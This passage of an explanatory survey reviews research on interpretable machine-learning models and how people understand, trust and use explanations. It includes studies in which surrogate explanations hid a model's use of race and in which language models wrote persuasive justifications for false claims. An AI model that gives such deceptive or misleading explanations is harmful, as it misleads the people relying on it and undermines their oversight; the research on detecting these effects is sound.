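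Extra conditions can also make a rule less convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention a study of forensic evidence in which people given weak evidence of guilt became less inclined to believe the accused was guilty. A weak condition might make a rule less convincing in the same way, and so might conditions that don't belong together. In earlier work, people more readily accepted a rule about European capitals of culture with many book publishers than one about capitals of culture where many airlines had been founded.

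### Fuller explanations of a model

Earlier studies had found similar preferences for whole models. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe one by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), who asked 100 students to compare trees and rule sets. The students found larger models easier to understand when the subject was employment conditions, but smaller ones easier when it was contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson thought the students knew more about employment, so the extra steps meant something to them. In a 1993 study, Igor Kononenko found that doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred a model that listed the weight of every feature for and against a diagnosis.

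These studies recorded what people liked or felt they understood, but Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, also assessed what people had learned. They built a system that recommended songs by finding people with similar taste and combining the predictions of 100 decision trees. They gave 17 participants explanations on paper that varied in soundness (how truthful each part is) and completeness (how much of the system they cover). After each song, they asked participants why the system had chosen it, and scored their understanding as the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones.

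| Soundness | Completeness | Explanation of each song | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A sample of the real trees | Three of the four best scores for understanding |
| Medium | Medium | One tree that imitated the 100 | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| High | Low | A sample of the real trees | Among the lowest scores |
| Low | High | One feature, such as loudness | Second-best average score, but the three lowest ratings for trust |

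The fullest explanations gave people the best understanding, and most people who saw them also trusted them. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the middle version to work best and the fullest one to overwhelm people. Explaining each song with a single feature made people suspicious. One participant could not understand why loudness kept coming up and nothing else did. The suspicion was justified, because the system used several features. People may therefore have distrusted these explanations as much because they were false as because they were short.

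Fuller explanations also had a drawback, because people who saw the real trees spent much of their attention on them and looked less often at the overview of the system, if they had one. With only four or five people in each group, one or two unusual participants could have changed the pattern. The study still suggests that shortening an explanation can harm understanding when it leaves out part of how the system works.

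### When people prefer a single cause

Other psychological evidence seems to point the opposite way. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) told students about an alien with two symptoms. One disease would cause both symptoms, while two other diseases would each cause one of them. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

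That could be a reasonable guess, since catching one disease is usually more likely than catching two. Lombrozo therefore gave another 144 students the number of cases among 750 aliens. In one version, 50 had the single disease, 250 had the second and 220 had the third. If the last two diseases are independent, the number of aliens with both should be about

750 × (250 / 750) × (220 / 750) ≈ 73

so the pair is more common than the single disease. Even so, 61% chose the single disease. When the pair was ten times as likely, more than a third still did. Across all the versions, students behaved as if the simpler explanation had started out about four times as likely as the other.

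This preference largely disappeared when students did not have to work out the combined probability. When Lombrozo told another group that about 73 aliens had both diseases, only 17% chose the single disease. People seem to rely on simplicity when they don't know the probability. Relying on it can also distort what they remember. In another experiment, students saw the aliens' test results instead of reading totals. When the single disease was half as likely as the pair, students who chose it estimated that 19% of aliens had it, while those who chose the pair estimated 8%. The true figure was about 7%.

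### How both preferences can hold

People can dislike extra causes and still like extra evidence, so the results from the students and from the people judging mushroom rules don't conflict. A disease is a hidden cause that someone has to assume, and each additional one is another assumption that could be wrong. A white veil or a silky stalk is visible on the mushroom, so adding it to a rule requires no new assumption about that mushroom and gives the reader another reason to accept the prediction.

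Even when explaining causes, people don't always prefer the simpler explanation. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, point out that simple explanations generally start out more probable, while complex ones often account better for what happened. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* describes an experiment with 544 adults. They strongly preferred one cause over two when there were two independent effects to explain, as with Lombrozo's aliens. They preferred one cause only modestly when there was a single effect that either one cause or two causes together could produce, and under a third arrangement they preferred two causes.

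*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) adds that the best length depends on what the listener can do with the information. If Charlie and Dana have both been stealing Bob's milk, an explanation of the half-empty carton should name them both. Details that would not help Bob only add length, which might be why people sometimes want brevity. In a user study for *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), participants compared scheduling explanations that cited two, three or four people's preferences. They clearly favoured the shorter ones, especially when the difference in length was larger.

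A designer can use different lengths for different purposes. "It has a trunk" is enough to identify an elephant, but leaves out the tusks, big ears and thick grey skin. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a method that predicts with a short rule and lists other typical features beside it. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these additions. The reader still has only one condition to check, which avoids the extra time that longer rules take. But the added features play no part in the prediction, so they could also make a wrong prediction more convincing.

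## When a simple explanation misleads

An explanation can seem clear and plausible but still leave people with a false belief. The reason shown by a surrogate model may differ from the one the original model used. A true explanation may omit the most important fact. Readers may also accept a clear display without checking it. Showing people the original model solves only the first problem.

### A rule that gives the wrong reason

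Suppose a lender's hidden model refuses every applicant over 60 and accepts everyone else. Someone fits a surrogate to its decisions, using records that include whether each applicant draws a pension. These are 1,000 invented applicants:

| | Draws a pension | Draws no pension |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60 (refused) | 190 | 10 |
| 60 or under (accepted) | 10 | 790 |

The surrogate is "refuse anyone who draws a pension". It matches the model on 190 + 790 = 980 applicants, so its fidelity, the share of cases on which the two agree, is 98%. Someone who checked ten random applicants would have an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of finding no mismatch.

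Yet the rule gives the wrong reason for every refusal. A 64-year-old who reads it might think she could get the loan by postponing her pension, but the lender would still refuse her. A regulator looking for an age limit would not find one.

The pension is so closely correlated with age that a rule can use it as a stand-in. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that such a rule can match the model's outputs perfectly. If two features always have the same value, rules based on either one give the same outputs, although only one of the rules describes the model.

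### The bail experiment

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such explanations change what people with legal training think of a model. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, and recruited 47 law students, 16 of whom said they knew bail decisions in depth. The students said which of the 37 features in the records a model should use and which it should leave out. They most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

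The researchers then built a model that the students ought to reject, a set of rules that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates. Its predictions were correct about 83% of the time. They randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either these rules or one of three surrogates, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. All the students read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

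| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups were tiny. The percentages fit 1 of 11 students who saw the real rules and 8 of 9 who saw the most persuasive surrogate, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, so there is little evidence that mentioning the features students wanted made them trust the model more. The students' reasons were mainly about whether race and gender appeared.

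Checking fidelity, or how often a surrogate's predictions match the model's, would not have protected the people who were misled. The surrogate that revealed the use of race matched the model on 98.9% of cases and the most persuasive one matched it on 98.2%, a difference of 7 defendants in every 1,000.

The other six students used interactive software that let them explore several explanations of the model, including how it treated defendants of different races. Only one would have deployed the model. Six people are too few to show how well this approach works, but the result fits the rest of the experiment, where students rejected the model once they saw that it used race.

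### Weights that absorb what a model leaves out

A sparse glass-box model can mislead people even though everything they read about its calculation is true. Take another invented formula for apartment prices:

price = $100,000 + $700 × floor area in square feet + $200,000 × number of bathrooms

To make the model smaller, the designer drops bathrooms and fits it again. Larger apartments tend to have more bathrooms. If there is one more for every 500 square feet, that is 0.002 of a bathroom per square foot, and the new weight on floor area is

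$700 + $200,000 × 0.002 = $1,100

In a linear model fitted by the usual method (least squares), the weight on a feature always absorbs part of a dropped one in this way:

new weight = old weight + weight of the dropped feature × average change in the dropped feature for each unit of the kept one

The $1,100 per square foot correctly describes how the smaller model works, and the model may still predict ordinary prices well, because floor area now also stands in for bathrooms. But an owner who adds 100 square feet to her living room might expect the price to rise by $110,000. The fuller formula adds only $70,000, because she has not added a bathroom.

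In the apartment experiments, the two-feature formula's weight on bathrooms may have included some of the value of bedrooms in the same way. That would help explain why the formula overpriced the apartments with odd layouts.

Keeping correlated features in a model can also mislead. Suppose a model of income includes years of education twice, under two names. It can split a weight of 8 into 5 and 3 without changing any prediction, and education will then look less important than it is. A sparsity penalty helps by removing the copy. But if the two features are similar but not identical, the penalty may keep whichever fits the training data slightly better, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the other has nothing to do with income.

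### Accurate details that distract

Designers can also leave out the facts that matter about a model and show others instead. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) used a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. They showed 83 people the profiles of eight candidates and the model's predictions, but not this rule, and asked them to judge whether each candidate would pass.

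One group saw little else except a note about who had developed the model. A second group also saw figures for its accuracy. A third saw these figures, charts comparing the candidate with others, and the real results of three similar candidates. All this information was accurate but irrelevant to how the model worked. The model's 93.7% accuracy was also less impressive than it looked, because predicting that everybody would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

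People with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others (p = 0.0025), and they also followed it more often when it was wrong. With the barest display, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem involving race or gender, a larger share than in either other group. Nobody worked out the whole rule.

A complete explanation would have taken one line and exposed the model immediately, so brevity was not the problem. The result is consistent with the study by Kulesza and colleagues, in which the fullest explanations gave people the best understanding of a music recommender. The extra details in that study described how the system worked, unlike those that Correll and colleagues added.

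### Data scientists who did not check

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave professional data scientists US census records from 1994 and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Some worked with an additive model and its curves, while others worked with a boosted-tree model and charts from SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the features. The two models were about equally accurate.

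The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they had changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age. They watched 11 people explore the data and answer questions, and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Only four people questioned the spike. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Three noticed that two features recorded the same information about education, and one noticed that federal employees appeared under three different names. Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

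Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with rearranged feature names, which made the least important features look the most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated the model favourably for deployment. Only 1.9% could accurately explain what the scores on the single-feature charts meant, and nearly half did not understand the scores at all.

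The additive model had advantages over SHAP. People read its charts more accurately and found the work less demanding. With rearranged names, they also doubted the model more than SHAP users did. But the two came with different charts, and the chart design may explain part of the difference.

The study shows that even trained people can look at a clear chart of something odd and not investigate it. More experienced participants read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model, which suggests that this tendency can weaken with practice. No group worked without charts, so the study can't show that the charts made people careless. Participants might have missed the same problems in a table of numbers.

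### How correct an explanation has to be

People may still learn something from an explanation that is only partly right. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how correct an explanation must be for people to predict a model. The researchers showed 200 people wavy lines and asked which of two classes an AI system would assign to each. The answer depended on one short stretch of the line, where a peak meant class A and a dip meant class B. This stretch could be anywhere, and the rest of the line had random peaks and dips of a similar size, so people needed a highlighted band to find it.

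The researchers shifted the band by different amounts, so it overlapped the right stretch fully or partly. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the system's answer each time, and then predicted its answers for 20 more. Random guessing would get 50% right.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average score | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
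| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Reducing the overlap to 70% clearly lowered people's scores. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the data are compatible with no loss or with a loss of nearly 15 percentage points. Going from 70% to 55% made little difference, and the researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more. They suggest that explanations stop helping below some threshold of overlap. However, people with a 70% overlap already scored close to chance, so their scores had little room to fall.

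Of the 51 people who were given a fully correct explanation, 23 scored at least 80%, while many others stayed near 50%. The band showed people where to look, but they still had to discover that peaks and dips mattered. Some people learned to predict the system without being able to say how it worked. Of the 23 high scorers, 12 described the right pattern, 9 described a wrong one and 2 described none.

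People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Among people with a correct band, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Among those with a 70% or 55% overlap, 40% and 37% agreed, respectively, although most of them could barely predict the AI.

Baer and colleagues varied how well the explanation marked what the system used, so their percentages are not comparable with the fidelity of a surrogate. The pension rule has a fidelity of 98%, but the one feature it mentions plays no part in the lender's model. Baer and colleagues' experiment also doesn't show whether the worst bands were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place, because every participant had some explanation.

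### Deceptive explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent justification for a false claim as easily as for a true one. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI verdict on each headline, which was sometimes wrong, and could revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

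A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Explanations were less convincing when their reasons did not support the conclusion, even if the reasons seemed to support it.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though the researchers had not preregistered this comparison. If people already lean towards the truth, an honest explanation has less room to change their ratings, so deception may not be more persuasive in itself. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in conversations about conspiracy theories and found no consistent advantage for truth.

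Explanations of an AI system's own answers can cause a similar problem. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked 205 people how much they trusted an AI's answers to questions on various subjects. When people based their trust on the explanation, their average trust was 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they relied on what they already knew, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. Knowledge helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, mainly because they trusted the right ones more.

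Arguments against an answer may also help. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people AI answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, half of them wrong. Their published scores imply these rates of acceptance:

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61% | 53% |
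| Arguments for it | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures only weakly support this, because one-sided arguments increased acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. With 25 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, the differences in the last column could also be due to chance.

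A larger experiment gives better evidence that explanations can persuade people without improving their decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues had 320 people judge whether students would pass a course or whether adults had high incomes. Explanations written by a language model made people follow its predictions more often, whether right or wrong, but did not measurably change the accuracy of their decisions (p = 0.44).

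These experiments mostly measured whether people believed an answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that a language model's explanation can still help human participants predict what the model will do. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which used other language models as the predictors, found that about 7% of explanations from leading models led every predictor to the wrong answer.

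### What a glass box leaves unsolved

Rudin recommends avoiding false surrogates by using a model that doesn't need one. The bail experiment supports this, since only about one in eleven students would deploy the model after reading its real rules. If an organization shows people the full calculation of the model it actually uses, nobody can give them a false account of which features the model uses.

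People still have to check what a simple model shows them. Most of the 11 data scientists did not question the spike at age 38, and participants in the apartment experiments often corrected a bad prediction less when they could see the model's weights.

Stand-ins for race and gender are harder to deal with because careful reading may not reveal them. The surrogate that persuaded 88% of the law students was a readable set of rules, so a court could use it as its actual model. That model would be fully open and would not mention race or gender, but it would make the same prediction as the objectionable model for about 98% of defendants. Lakkaraju and Bastani did not test this, but the students would probably have approved of it just as readily, because they judged mainly by whether race and gender appeared.

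If the lender made the pension rule its real model, it would refuse 95% of applicants over 60 and about 1% of everyone else, even though the rule doesn't use age. Some people would find this acceptable because the rule treats all pensioners alike, while others would object to the result. Neither group could work out the result from the rule alone. They would need to compare refusals by age, which the lender can do only if it records applicants' ages.

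## Whether simple models lead to better decisions

People can understand a model and still make no better decisions with it. In the first apartment experiment, participants' price estimates were about equally accurate whether the model was open or hidden. But those participants used the model as an adviser, whose predictions they could accept or override. A simple model can also serve as a rule that a person learns and applies without a computer. To benefit from understanding an adviser, a person has to work out which predictions to reject, whereas applying a rule only requires remembering it and following it correctly.

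### Explained and unexplained advice

Three experiments tested whether people make better decisions when a model's predictions come with an explanation. All three used black-box models with post-hoc explanations, so they are only indirect evidence about open models.

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, compared explanations with outcome feedback (telling people the true outcome). They ran the experiment twice, with 800 people from Mechanical Turk and 711 from Prolific, and paid people more for accurate answers. Participants read about 12 couples who had met at speed-dating events and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then went through the couples again with predictions from a boosted-tree model that was right about 79% of the time.

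Some people saw only the prediction. Others also saw a chart of the features that mattered most to the model overall, or a chart of the features behind that particular prediction. Within each of these groups, some people learned the real outcome after each answer. The midpoints of the published confidence intervals give these effects, in standard deviations:

| Added to the prediction | Weight of advice, two experiments | Error in final estimates, two experiments |
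|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | +0.30, +0.27 | −0.16, −0.05 |
| Chart for the whole model | +0.15, +0.09 | −0.06, 0.00 |
| Chart for the one prediction | +0.13, +0.14 | −0.05, +0.01 |

Neither chart significantly reduced people's errors. Ahn and colleagues conclude that explanations did not reliably make people follow the model more closely either. That conclusion may be too cautious, since all four estimated effects are positive and pooling the two experiments makes chance an unlikely explanation. However, the result depended on how the researchers treated people's first estimates when these were already close to the model's prediction.

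Feedback made people follow the model more, but it reduced their errors by much less, and the reduction was significant only in the first experiment. The researchers attribute this to more extreme reactions. With feedback, people moved past the model's prediction in 21% of cases, up from 8% without it, and moved away from the prediction in 7%, up from 3%. Moving away made people less accurate. The evidence that moving past the prediction did harm is weaker, because the researchers' curve shows the greatest improvement at a weight of advice of about 2, where people move twice the distance from their initial estimate to the prediction.

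Their measure of error may explain this. If a couple has a 70% chance of wanting a second date, someone who answers 70% will have an average error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while someone who answers 100% will have an average error of 0.30. People can therefore lower their average error by exaggerating. Ahn and colleagues also chose not to score whether people followed the model when it was wrong, so the experiments can't show how explanations affected over-reliance.

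In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) trained a model on the records of defendants whom COMPAS had scored, using six features such as age and prior convictions. They then asked 559 people on Mechanical Turk to each rate 30 defendants' risk of committing another crime before trial, on a scale from 0 to 10. One group saw only the defendant's profile, a second also saw the model's score, and four more saw the score with an explanation.

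The researchers scored each rating like this:

score = 1 − (f − o)²

Here f is the rating as a probability, and o is 1 if the defendant reoffended and 0 if not. Someone who gives a 7 to a defendant who does not reoffend scores 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The model's average was 0.80, and the published figures imply an average of about 0.71 for people without the model. The gain in the table below is the share of the gap between these two averages that each group closed.

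| What people saw with the profile | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score only | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Score and the direction of every feature's effect | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Score and the strongest feature in each direction | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Score and three varied counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Score and three counterfactuals that changed only certain features | 0.74 | 0.38 |

The counterfactuals were altered versions of the defendant that would have switched the model's rating between high and low risk. No explanation significantly improved on the score alone. Simplifying the explanations didn't help. Both shorter or more restricted versions had a lower gain than the fuller ones, although the researchers reported no test of that difference.

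One explanation, the varied counterfactuals, did seem to reduce over-reliance. People who saw it did significantly better than people who saw only the score on defendants whom the model had misclassified (p < 0.05). But their overall average was no higher, so they probably did worse on defendants whom the model had classified correctly. The same pattern would appear if they gave every score less weight, without spotting any mistakes. With four explanations tested, one result at this level could also be due to chance.

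In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) asked 300 people yes-or-no questions. Half judged whether someone had a high income, and half judged whether a defendant would reoffend. An AI model was right about 84% of the time on income and about 69% of the time on reoffending. In each half, 50 people had no AI, 50 saw the model's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with a short rule. The rule, called an anchor, lists a few facts about the case that are enough to determine the model's prediction. Everyone judged 50 cases and learned the right answer after each.

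Both groups with AI were more accurate on incomes than the group without it, but adding an explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.28). The three groups did not differ significantly on reoffending. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that if they had not included a group that saw only the AI's predictions, they might have wrongly credited the explanations with the improvement on incomes.

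People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. The explanations did not significantly improve that sense or change how often people followed the AI overall (p = 0.62). Only 14 of the 200 people who had the AI's help were more accurate than the AI. When predicting reoffending, 10 people without explanations and 3 with them beat it, a gap that would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

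### Why understanding an adviser may not help

People with some ability to spot a model's mistakes can still lose accuracy by overriding it. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A person who reverses some of its predictions improves on its accuracy only if more than half of the reversed predictions were among the 20 wrong ones.

| How the person overrides | Wrong predictions reversed | Right predictions reversed | Final number right |
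|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| In 20 random cases | 4 | 16 | 68 |
| In half of the wrong cases and a fifth of the right ones | 10 | 16 | 74 |
| In 5 cases where they know something important that the model lacks | 4 | 1 | 83 |

The person in the third row is two and a half times as likely to override a wrong prediction as a right one. They still lose six points of accuracy, because the model makes four times as many right predictions as wrong ones. Overriding helps only if

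override rate when the model is wrong / override rate when it is right > p / (1 − p)

where p is the model's accuracy. For this model the ratio has to be above 4. For the two models in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, it had to be above about 2.2 for reoffending and 5.2 for incomes, which may be why 13 of the 14 people who beat the AI were judging reoffending. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to be above 19. The better the model, the more selective a person has to be.

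The last row describes the broken leg problem. For example, a lawyer might know that a defendant has just gone into hospital and will miss a court date. A glass box could help her see that the model doesn't use this fact. But she has to know the fact already, and she still has to recognise that it matters in this case and not in others.

Explanations may be more useful to people who know the subject. Ahn and colleagues describe a study by Wang and Yin that compared four kinds of explanation. When people knew little about the subject, none of the four helped them judge when to trust the model. When the subject was more familiar, two helped modestly. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports that explanations showing each feature's contribution worked well for people with some knowledge of the subject, however complex the model was.

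An explanation can also help by teaching people about the task itself. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that an explanation is valuable only if it adds information that people could not already use. It reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to recognise fake hotel reviews. They were poor at this on their own, and all three kinds of explanation improved their accuracy. The researchers suggest first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack.

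### Results across many experiments

Large reviews also find that explanations add little to the average accuracy of decisions. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) combined the results of experiments on classification tasks. People did better with explained AI advice than with no advice, but little of that improvement came from the explanations. The type of explanation made no clear difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

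Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments on people, AI systems and combinations of the two, as Bayer reports in *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don’t*. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), the combinations were on average less accurate than whichever of the two did better alone. Combinations beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI when it was better. This would be expected if people find it hard to override a good model only when it is wrong. Whether the AI gave explanations did not account for the differences between studies.

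An alternative to having people judge AI advice is to have a person and the AI judge each case separately, with a second person deciding if they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares this procedure with explained AI advice by reanalyzing experiments in which 1,423 people made 50,390 decisions using such advice. The procedure was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. Among expert dermatologists, adding explanations to the advice did not improve accuracy, while the procedure raised it by 3 percentage points. The procedure did worse on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51.1% of the time, so a second person's judgment added little.

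These results were recalculated from decisions people had already made, not from tests of working teams. Unlike an explanation, the procedure also takes a second person's time whenever the first disagrees with the AI.

### Rules that people can apply in their heads

A simple model has a clearer advantage when nobody has a computer to hand, or when the people making decisions are inconsistent. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, developed a method for building rules that judges, doctors or managers could use from memory. They call it select, regress and round:

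1. **Select** a few features, adding at each step the one that most improves the model.
2. **Regress** the outcome on those features, which gives each a weight.
3. **Round** the weights to small whole numbers.

In the last step, the designer chooses the largest weight allowed, M, and rescales the others to match:

rounded weight = round(M × weight / largest weight, ignoring signs)

With M = 3, for example, weights of 1.2, 0.7 and −0.3 become 3, 1.75 and −0.75, which round to 3, 2 and −1. Most of the features are yes-or-no facts, so the user just adds up the points for those that apply.

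Jung and colleagues used the method to estimate the risk that a defendant released before trial would miss a court date. A version with five features gave 3 points for unstable housing, the same as for two previously missed court dates. Counting housing may improve the prediction, but it could also harm poor defendants. After talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, the researchers kept only age and previously missed court dates. The short list of points made the housing item easy to find and remove.

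The final rule gives 3 points for ages 18 to 20, 2 for ages 21 to 30, 1 for ages 31 to 50, and none for anyone older. It adds 2 points for one missed court date or 3 for two or more. These are the possible totals:

| Age | None missed | One missed | Two or more missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 21–30 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 31–50 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The researchers would release everyone with a total below 3.5 and set bail for the rest. A 25-year-old who has missed one court date scores 2 + 2 = 4, so the court would set bail. A 40-year-old with the same record scores 1 + 2 = 3, so the court would release them without bail.

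### What the bail records can show

Jung and colleagues estimated the effects of this rule from 165,000 past cases involving non-violent offences, in which no judge had used it. The judges had released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants missed a court date. The researchers estimate that under the rule, 79% would have been released without bail and 13.0% of all defendants would have missed a court date. The rule performed almost identically to a random forest that used all 64 available features.

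The estimate needs some guesswork, because nobody knows what defendants would have done if the judge had made a different decision. Where the judge and the rule agreed, the researchers used the real outcome. Where they disagreed, they used a statistical model's estimate of the chance that the defendant would have missed a date. In their made-up example, three of five defendants have real outcomes of 0, 1 and 0, where 1 means a missed date. The estimates for the other two are 0.7 and 0.3. The rule's expected failure rate is therefore

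(0 + 1 + 0 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 5 = 40%

This estimate could be too optimistic if judges had set bail based on something missing from the records, such as how a defendant behaved in court. To check, the researchers repeated the calculation for each judge. The estimated failure rate stayed at about 12% to 14%, even for judges who had agreed with the rule in nearly 80% of cases, where most of the outcomes were known rather than estimated. This makes a large error less likely, but it doesn't replace testing the rule in court.

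Part of the estimated gain comes from consistency. Some judges released more than 90% of defendants, while others released only about half. Among defendants with two or more missed court dates, judges released about a third of both the youngest and the oldest group, although the rule gives the youngest 6 points and the oldest 3.

Simple rules also did fairly well on 21 other datasets, again in tests on past records. Rules with up to five features ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 87% of the time on average, about the same as logistic regression using every feature. A random forest did better, averaging 92%. Jung and colleagues left out tasks such as recognising images, which people could not reduce to a few points.

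The human judgement that a simple rule would replace may already be simple. *Man and machine* (2026) describes an experiment by Dhami and Ayton on bail decisions, in which a rule with two factors best described the decisions of 75.5% of participants. If most judges use two factors, even though they often say they weigh many, a court may lose little by giving them a rule based on two better ones.

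Some evidence also suggests that people can learn simple rules and use them well. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites an experiment by Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson in which military officers learned either short decision rules or more complex methods. Both groups made equally accurate decisions, which suggests that the simpler training was good enough, but not that it led to better decisions.

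*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* also argues that judges should decide case by case when they have important information that an algorithm lacks. A court could let them override the score for that reason, but the score would then go back to being advice. Even with a score that is easy to add up, overrides would improve decisions only if judges were selective enough in using them.

### Short tips from a machine

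Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, tested machine-derived rules on people. They built a computer game in which the player runs a kitchen and has to serve four burgers as quickly as possible. The player assigns chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who work at different speeds. Leaving a worker idle can be better than giving them a task they do slowly, because a more suitable task may come up soon.

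The researchers first recorded how 355 people played without help. They then used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its actions, to find out how good each possible move was. For every candidate tip of the form "if this is the situation, do that", they estimated

value of the tip = average of [Q(s, tip's move) − Q(s, player's move)]

over the recorded moves. Here Q(s, a) is the best final result still possible after making move a in situation s. Suppose that letting the server cook now would allow the player to finish in 34 steps, while leaving her idle would mean at least 37. The tip is then worth 3 steps at that moment. The method therefore favours tips that correct costly mistakes over tips that correct frequent but harmless ones.

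In the main experiment, 2,328 new players received either no tip or one of three tips: one from this method, the one that experienced players had most often recommended, or one from a cruder method that looked for common moves in perfect play.

With all three workers, the best possible time was 20 steps. The machine's tip was that the chef should never plate. Players who saw this tip finished their last round in 22.5 steps on average, significantly faster than every other group. Of these players, 35% achieved the best possible time, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups.

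The benefit was greater in a harder version, where the chef left after two rounds. The machine's tip was "Server should cook twice", which frees the sous-chef for other work but sounds like bad advice because the server cooks slowly. Players with this tip averaged 37.1 steps in the last round, and 19% achieved the best possible result of 34 steps, compared with fewer than 1% in each of the other groups. Players without a tip needed four rounds to do as well as this group did in its first.

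People were more willing to follow the tip from experienced players, "Server should cook once", which seemed more natural but made perfect play impossible. The machine's tip seemed less plausible but was more useful. As players gained practice, the share who followed it more than doubled over four rounds, and many went on to discover other parts of the best strategy that the tip did not cover.

All the tips were short, so their different effects must have come from their content. In the harder version, the cruder method's tip, "Sous-chef should plate twice", was part of the best strategy, yet players who saw it did worse than players with no tip. It concerned moves near the end of the game, when players had little chance to recover lost time. Bastani and colleagues did not compare short tips with longer instructions or with advice on every move, so their experiment shows that a short tip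 can work but does not show that shorter advice is better. Players also saw their tip in every round, so it is unclear whether they would have played as well later without it.

### When simplicity improved decisions

Among these experiments, short advice clearly improved people's decisions only in the kitchen game, where conditions were favourable. Players were making a serious mistake that they rarely discovered alone, one sentence was enough to correct it, and they could try the advice several times and see the results. They also had no private information that would have justified ignoring a correct tip. The advice was simple, but it came from a black-box network, so the improvement can't be credited to a simple model.

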